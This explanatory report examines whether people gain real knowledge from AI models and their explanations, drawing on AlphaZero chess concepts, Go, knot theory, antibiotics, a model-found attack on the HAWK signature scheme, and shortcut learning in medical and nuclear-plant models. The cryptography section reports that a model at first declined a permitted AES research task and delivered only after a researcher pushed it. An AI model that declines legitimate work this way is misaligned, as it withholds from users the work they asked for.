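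This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to players. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They found positions that exemplified the concept, then chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

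The researchers then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Of every 1,000 candidate directions, about 17 would survive both stages.

Because the novelty test depends on what people play, an idea that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to use could pass as new. The study's description of one concept also combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and the researchers admit that they can't fully put the concept into words.

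### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried about four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
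|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

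Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't just chance.

It's harder to say what caused the players' improvement, because the study describes no control group. Schut and colleagues say the later puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions and then tried the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with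 the computer students, and those taught the concepts did better. For people, the experiment suggests that studying AlphaZero's moves helped, but not that searching inside the network for concepts did.

A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But if a doctor learned to agree with a dosing model, that would not show whether patients were better off.

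### What happened to professional Go

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for about ten years, without researchers arranging it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and from 2017 players had their own strong programs to study with.

To measure the effect, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the moves a program would have chosen. It scored each human move by how much it lowered the estimated probability of winning compared with the program's choice. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarise research by Choi and colleagues, who found that decision quality was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Decision quality then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger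 players gaining considerably more.

Other things were changing in Go at the same time. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players now keep more of these connected fights open at once. The rise peaked in 2016–2019, but it began in 2008, long before any program could beat a top professional. The paper links the start to early programs such as *Crazy Stone*, but this is a guess based on timing. Keeping more connected fights open isn't in itself a sign of better play, since beginners' games have more of them than masters' games.

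The internet may explain some of the change. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that opening moves had been changing faster ever since players could meet online. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly changes soon returned to their earlier size, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim tracked mainly the first two moves of each game, so the study could easily miss improvements later in the game. The study also suggests that the old openings were sound, because programs trained without human games arrived at many of the same ones.

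The best evidence that the programs themselves made a difference comes from Go players in the South Korean army. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Shin and colleagues in which players who had no access to the new programs during their service did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. A general trend in Go or the spread of the internet would not easily explain the difference. Military service might, if it also left players less time to train. A small group can also improve without the change reaching statistical significance.

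Players may also be copying moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program much more often since 2017, and raises the possibility that players copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Go players do defer to authority. Beheim describes an opening move that was increasingly popular and had a respectable record, but disappeared from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor in 1996. But copying can't explain good moves in positions that nobody has seen before, and Shin and colleagues found that better decisions were associated with greater novelty.

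The Go results offer only limited encouragement to people who hope to learn from explanations, because players mostly asked programs for the best move and its chance of winning, not for explanations. Players could also try an idea in their own games and find out within hours whether it worked for them, while an engineer who learns a new warning sign for leaks may wait months for the next leak.

### Findings that began with an explanation

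Attributions have led to at least one new theorem. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes work on knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Some properties of a knot are algebraic, such as its signature, which is a whole number. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as the volume of that space. The mathematicians suspected that the two kinds of property were related but didn't know how.

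They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities, and it was right for about 78% of the knots they tested it on. This showed that there was a relationship to find. To learn which quantities mattered, they averaged the size of the gradient over many knots:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the geometric quantities, $X$ is the set of knots and $L$ is the network's prediction error. Three quantities had clearly higher attribution scores than the rest, and all three describe the geometry very close to the knot. A new network given only these three did about as well as the original, which suggests that their high scores weren't an accident.

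The attribution didn't show how to combine the three. The mathematicians did that themselves, by forming a ratio that they called the natural slope. They conjectured that the slope is roughly twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1 \, \text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

The proposed limit held for several large collections of knots, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it, added another geometric quantity to the limit and proved the corrected version. The network's success suggested that a rule existed, and the attribution suggested what it involved. A proof was still needed to confirm the rule, because a great deal of data had supported the wrong one.

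In biology, researchers use laboratory experiments to confirm what they learn from models. For *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to predict which of about 12 million other compounds would kill the bacteria without poisoning human cells.

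For each promising compound, a search program looked for a part of the molecule that the network would still rate highly on its own. This resembles the sufficiency test described earlier. If many promising compounds share the same part, that part may define a new class of antibiotics, and chemists can then design other members of the class.

The researchers tested 283 compounds. Those that worked were more likely to belong to the classes the explanations had suggested. Compounds from one class also reduced infections in mice, including infections with bacteria that resist common antibiotics. These tests confirm that the compounds work and that the shared structure is a helpful guide. It took separate experiments to show how the compounds kill bacteria, and clinical trials would have to show whether the drugs are safe and effective in people.

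A medical result from January 2026 is at an earlier stage. The biotechnology company Prima Mente had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Researchers at Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found that the model relied heavily on fragment length. They then built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length, and it also worked in a separate group of patients.

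Finding the pattern in a separate group makes it less likely to be an accident of the original data. But how a clinic handles a blood sample can change the lengths of its DNA fragments. If clinics treat samples from memory patients differently from samples from healthy volunteers, the same misleading pattern could appear in both groups. To rule this out, researchers would have to collect new samples from people who had not yet been diagnosed, handle them all identically, and wait to see who developed the disease.

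### Knowledge that a model states outright

In these cases, people had to study a model's scores or internal activity to work out what it had learned. Language models can write their findings down. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

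HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. It worked as a group of agents with access to published research and mathematical software. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

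The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, the expected work falls from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and would then lose much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, soon after the announcement. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, the home institution of some of the designers, also credits the model with helping to find the weakness.

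People could use this discovery without looking inside the model or knowing whether its written reasoning was faithful, because the attack recovers keys regardless of how the model came up with it. With AlphaZero, the researchers had to find a concept, test whether it was useful and guess at its meaning, and the grandmasters still received only examples. A stated result is much easier to pass on, and HAWK's designers could read and check this one within weeks.

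However, a model's written answers can pass on human assumptions as well as new knowledge. A model can state only what it has managed to put into words, and it may not look for things that it treats as impossible. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher. At first the model declined to try because, it said, so many people had studied AES that nothing easy was left to find, which is roughly what a human expert might have said. It found a better attack only after a researcher told it that models give up too soon and kept pushing it to aim for something publishable.

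### How quickly a discovery can be checked

The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it runs entirely on a computer. A tester can create a random secret key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Nothing outside the computer can affect the test, because a signature method's specification defines it completely.

The attack on AES took far longer to check. It applies to a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, and it needs about $2^{105}$ encrypted messages, which is too many for anyone to run it. Mythos Preview developed the attack in a week. Two Anthropic researchers could check it by reading and calculating, but they needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject. Anthropic expects that checking will increasingly hold up research as models produce more results.

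Records alone can't settle whether a rule about a power plant is true. Suppose engineers learn from a model that pump vibration is an early sign of a leak. They can check records from other pumps and other years to see whether the pattern was a coincidence, caused by one worn pump for example. They can also test the rule in a simulator, but a simulator contains only the physics its designers put into it. If the designers didn't know that leaks make pumps vibrate, the simulated pump won't vibrate, and the rule will look wrong even if it's right.

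An experiment on a test rig would be more convincing. Engineers could open a small leak at random times and measure the vibration. Because the timing is random, wear on the pump can't systematically coincide with the leaks, so a consistent rise in vibration during the leaks would show that they cause it.

The rule would then need a trial in a working plant, where the system records its warnings before anyone knows whether there is a leak. Leaks are rare, so this takes time. If a rule misses a share $m$ of leaks, the chance that it catches all of the next $n$ is

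$$(1-m)^n$$

If a rule misses 5% of leaks, its chance of catching $n$ leaks in a row falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 59. The engineers would have to see the rule catch 59 leaks in a row before they could be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than 5%. At four leaks a year per plant, this would take almost 15 years at one plant, or about one year across 15 similar plants. The engineers would also have to count false alarms, because a rule that always raises an alarm catches every leak.

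Even a rule that passes these checks would be useful only as a warning. The experiment on the test rig would show that leaks cause vibration, not the reverse, so reducing the vibration might not prevent leaks.

This problem is common with medical treatments. Hospital records show what happened to sepsis patients who received high doses of vasopressors, but doctors give high doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. A model can adjust for how ill the patients were only as far as the records describe it. To find out whether a different dose would save lives, researchers usually have to assign doses at random in a trial, with safeguards for the patients, and wait for the outcomes.

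Slow checks become a bigger problem when a model suggests many rules at once. If engineers tested 100 rules that each miss 5% of leaks, on average about five would catch all 59 test leaks by luck. The engineers would need new leaks to retest those five.

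## Cases in which the model or human knowledge was wrong

People often have to act on a model's output long before anyone could finish tests like these. They can go wrong by trusting either a model that has learned a shortcut or incomplete human knowledge. Researchers have documented cases of both.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The project still decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

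The reason came from a different program, which learned readable if-then rules from the same kind of data. One rule said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needed medical training to question this. When the team asked doctors at its next meeting, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

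Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 90% of patients with asthma receive intensive treatment and 5% of those die, while 30% of the rest die. Then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.075$$

About 11% of all patients in the 2015 dataset died. A model trained on such records would rate asthma patients as low-risk because hospital treatment made them look safe, and it would recommend treating them at home. Without the hospital treatment, their risk at home would be 30%.

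Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs should take the rule into account, because it correctly predicts what happens to asthma patients under normal care. An attribution showing that asthma lowered a patient's risk score could therefore be faithful to the model and reflect a true pattern in the data, and still lead to a fatal decision. A doctor could see the problem only by knowing how hospitals had treated the patients in the training data.

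Nobody looked inside the neural networks in this famous example, so it provides limited evidence about attributions. The team read the rule in another model and assumed that the more accurate networks had learned it too. The team knew ways to repair the networks' handling of asthma, but rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. For example, they might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if those women had also received aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

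Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found that this caution had been justified. They trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Experts can plot each curve and see how, for example, age changes the score. The model had learned the asthma pattern. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, two patterns that the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation.

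Some of the other curves are still puzzling, because being able to read the model exactly did not tell Caruana and colleagues which of its patterns were true of patients. For example, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artefact of the model.

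The doctors' account of hospital practice settled the question about asthma. A direct test would mean withholding intensive care from some asthma patients, and Caruana (2017) notes in slides for a later talk that collecting such data would be unethical. The doctors' account is convincing because asthma is a known danger in pneumonia, but experts can also explain away a real discovery with a convincing story. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts redraw a suspicious curve by hand, which is a good repair unless the experts are wrong, in which case it puts their mistake into the model.

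### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many teams reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these models before looking at any explanation, because several of the teams had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. A model could then predict the diagnosis perfectly in that data from any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering.

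DeGrave and colleagues built similar models to find out what they would learn. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that research teams usually publish instructions for making a model rather than the model itself, so the audit covered hundreds of reconstructions. The audit shows what models built this way tend to learn, but not what any particular published model had learned.

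The reconstructed models did well on new X-rays from the collections used in training, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. This drop showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. Heat maps gave some clues, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, and the diaphragm.

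To test the clue about the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. When the researchers instead swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the infected patient's odds more. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows that the letters influenced the model.

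DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model of this kind often works only in the hospital where it was developed, and could lead doctors elsewhere to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. The models probably did little harm in this case, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and DeGrave thought the models were rarely, if ever, used clinically. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it's unclear whether anyone there used it on patients.

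A radiologist using one of these models might well have missed the problem. Janizek told the Allen School that the system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many. If the heat map happened to highlight the lungs, the radiologist would have had no reason for suspicion. The case therefore supports giving heat maps to engineers who audit models more strongly than it supports giving them to the models' users.

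DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying only on tests in other hospitals, because some shortcuts work there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the original and the new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. They conclude that developers should have to examine explanations before using a model on patients.

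Heat maps can also miss shortcuts, however. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one kind of difference between the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight, as with the blurred backgrounds in the planted-fault tests. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and shortcuts were a major reason.

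### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers had looked for the cause outside the knee, for example in stress. A 2021 study tested whether the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out.

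The researchers trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, and tested it on 1,295 patients it had not seen. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade and 6.1 among those with the same network score. The standard grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

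The choice of training target made this possible. A network trained only to reproduce doctors' grades would have learned to miss whatever the doctors missed. This network also learned to predict the grades, but only as a secondary task to help it learn medically useful features.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how another team used X-rays from the same research programme to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees don't contain this information, so the models must have relied on things like differences between clinics and their X-ray equipment. When the researchers blocked one shortcut, the models used another. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says the burden of proof "just goes way up" when people use models to discover new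 medical patterns.

The pain network could have used a similar shortcut by recognising signs of a patient's race and predicting more pain for Black patients. Its score would then account for part of the gap without revealing anything about arthritis. The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups, and they found no sign that it depended on one clinic. The network therefore learned more than race, but race may still have contributed to the 43%.

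A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained a version of the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse data accounted for 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The researchers attribute the difference to what a network can learn from diverse patients, though a shortcut could explain some of it. The standard grade very probably misses something about the knee, but how much is less certain.

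Trusting the grade could keep patients from getting treatment, because people with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. If doctors used the network's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't test whether those patients would benefit. If the network's score partly reflected a shortcut, some of them might have an operation that didn't help.

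Explanations contributed little to this discovery. The researchers made a heat map by covering one patch of the X-ray at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. It showed that the network responded to the knee, but they couldn't tell which features of the knee mattered. Radiologists therefore have good reason to think they are missing something, but still don't know what to look for.

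### Move 37 and a losing game

In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, some expert commentators mistook a good move for a bad one. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, when players at that stage normally preferred the third or fourth. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, and it went on to win the game.

One win is weak evidence that any single move in a game of 211 was good, and AlphaGo's odd moves were not always good. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a series of strange moves that were mistakes, and it lost. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program whenever its moves looked wrong would have been misled two games later. Further play and analysis eventually distinguished the good move from the bad ones, but an operator who has to accept or reject a diagnosis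 can't wait for that.

### A filter for strange reasons in a nuclear plant

Designers can also settle a conflict between a model and human knowledge before the operator sees it. Shin, Kang and colleagues do this in an interface for nuclear plants, described in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (2025). Their model receives 391 parameters from 30 systems of a simulated plant and distinguishes normal operation from 15 abnormal events, such as leaks and stuck valves. They arrange the parameters on a grid that resembles a map of the plant so that the network can pick up local patterns. In 315 new simulated scenarios, the model was right 99.98% of the time.

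The interface uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score each parameter's contribution to the diagnosis. It keeps only positive contributions, so the operator doesn't see evidence against the diagnosis. Even then, high scores can appear throughout the map, including in places with no clear connection to the event.

To tidy this up, Shin and colleagues use a diagram of how mass and energy flow through the plant. Starting from the diagnosed event $d$, a program traces the paths along which its effects could spread. Each system $c$ on a path receives the highest score of any of its parameters, $r_c$, and the program picks the path with the largest total:

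$$b^* = \arg\max_{b \in B(d)} \sum_{c \in b} r_c$$

Here $B(d)$ is the set of possible paths for that diagnosis. The operator sees only the systems on the chosen path. For a leak in a steam generator tube, the filter changed the list of main causes as follows:

| List | Systems |
|---|---|
| Existing procedure | Pressurizer, reactor coolant system, volume control tank, charging system |
| Raw attribution | Essential service water system, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater |
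| After the filter | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |

The raw list has nothing in common with the procedure. The filter removed the essential service water system, which Shin and colleagues describe as outside the operators' scope of understanding, and added the pressurizer, which operators would expect to see.

An operator facing an alarm may have to consider hundreds of possible events, so a filtered list of three systems connected by a physical flow is easier to understand and use. Selecting a system brings up the recent trend of its most relevant parameters, so the operator can check whether they are consistent with a leak. The filter also kept the feedwater heater, which the procedure doesn't list, and Shin and colleagues suggest that operators could gain new insights from such cases.

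But the service water system may have been the most informative item on the raw list. It also ranked among the main causes when the model diagnosed a very different event, a loss of vacuum in the condenser, and the filter removed it again. Its high score could reflect a shortcut, an error in the attribution method or a real connection that the flow diagram leaves out. Shin and colleagues accept that the system may be relevant to the model's diagnosis of the lost vacuum, but they remove it because it could interfere with operators' reasoning. The system has only six parameters, so engineers could easily set them to normal values and rerun the model to check whether the diagnosis depends on them.

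The filter limits discoveries to connections its designers already knew. The feedwater heater was missing from the procedure, but the flow diagram already showed it. If leaks made a pump vibrate and the diagram didn't include that connection, the filter would remove the vibration even if it was a useful warning. It would also let through a shortcut that happened to lie on a plausible path.

Wrong diagnoses are a bigger problem, because the filter assumes that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a broken thermometer in the service water system makes the model report a steam generator leak. The service water system scores 0.9, the steam generator 0.4 and the feedwater heater 0.3. The filter looks for a path that fits a steam generator leak, so it keeps the steam generator and the feedwater heater and drops the service water system. The operator may know that the thermometer is broken, but sees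 only a sensible explanation for a leak that doesn't exist.

Shin and colleagues ran a deletion test on the unfiltered scores, replacing up to ten parameters with normal values. Relevance propagation did better than a gradient map and Grad-CAM, although performance fell only a little with any of them. Because the test didn't use the filtered scores, it doesn't show how faithful the operator's list is.

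The paper reports no tests with operators, and its three worked examples are all correct diagnoses, for which a tidier explanation can only help. Shin and colleagues call for a usability evaluation, which would show whether operators understand the display. It would also need to include wrong diagnoses to show whether the filter makes errors harder to catch.

Shin and Lee, from the same laboratory, describe a possible safeguard in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*. They feed the attributions into a second model that estimates whether the diagnosis can be trusted. This second model could use the full set of scores while the operator sees a simpler list. However, it would need to be trained on examples of wrong diagnoses, and a diagnostic model that is nearly always right in the simulator produces few.

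*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that offers several possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each. It also shows how well the diagnosis fits the conditions in the written procedure, and whether any instruments seem faulty. This would help with the broken thermometer if the separate instrument check caught the fault. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations missing from their training data, and can do worse in real plants than in simulators. Their paper, too, covers only the design.

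### Who noticed, and which cases nobody reports

These cases differ in what made people suspicious and in how much evidence they could get afterwards.

| Case | What revealed the conflict | Evidence from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma rule | A readable rule contradicted common sense | Doctors' account of how hospitals treated asthma patients |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Infected and uninfected patients came from different collections | X-rays from other hospitals |
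| Knee pain | Patients reported more pain than their grades suggested | Patients' reports of pain, without a test of treatment |
| Move 37 | Commentators saw an unconventional move | The rest of the game and later analysis |
| Service water system | The attribution did not fit the flow diagram | None so far |

In these cases, no operator used an attribution to catch a wrong decision during normal work. Researchers found the asthma rule and the COVID-19 shortcuts while developing or auditing models, when they had time to investigate. Attributions helped most with the COVID-19 models, where researchers used them to decide what to test.

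Case reports also make faults seem easier to notice than they are, because people can only report the faults they notice. Suppose 100 models rely on shortcuts, and the shortcut looks odd in 40 of them and sensible in 60. If people notice half of the odd shortcuts and one in twenty of the sensible ones, they will report 20 odd shortcuts and 3 sensible ones, and the other 77 models will stay in use. Anyone reading the reports would conclude that 87% of shortcuts look odd, when the true figure is 40%.

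Most models are never re-examined years later with a better tool, so the pneumonia project is a rare chance to see what people miss. The original team noticed one misleading pattern in the data. If Caruana and colleagues are right about lung disease and chest pain, there were at least two more of the same kind, and researchers found them only because they returned to the same records two decades later with a better tool.

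Rejecting a true pattern leaves even less evidence than accepting a false one. If a doctor dismisses a true pattern as a shortcut, the patient receives the usual treatment and nobody learns that a better one was available. Failed discoveries can also go unreported, because a company has little reason to announce that a promising pattern came from the way clinics handle blood samples.

To estimate how often explanations reveal errors or discoveries, researchers would have to choose a set of models in advance, examine all of them and publish the results even when they found nothing. Planted-fault tests come closest because the researchers know how many faults there are, but these tests include only faults that someone thought to plant.
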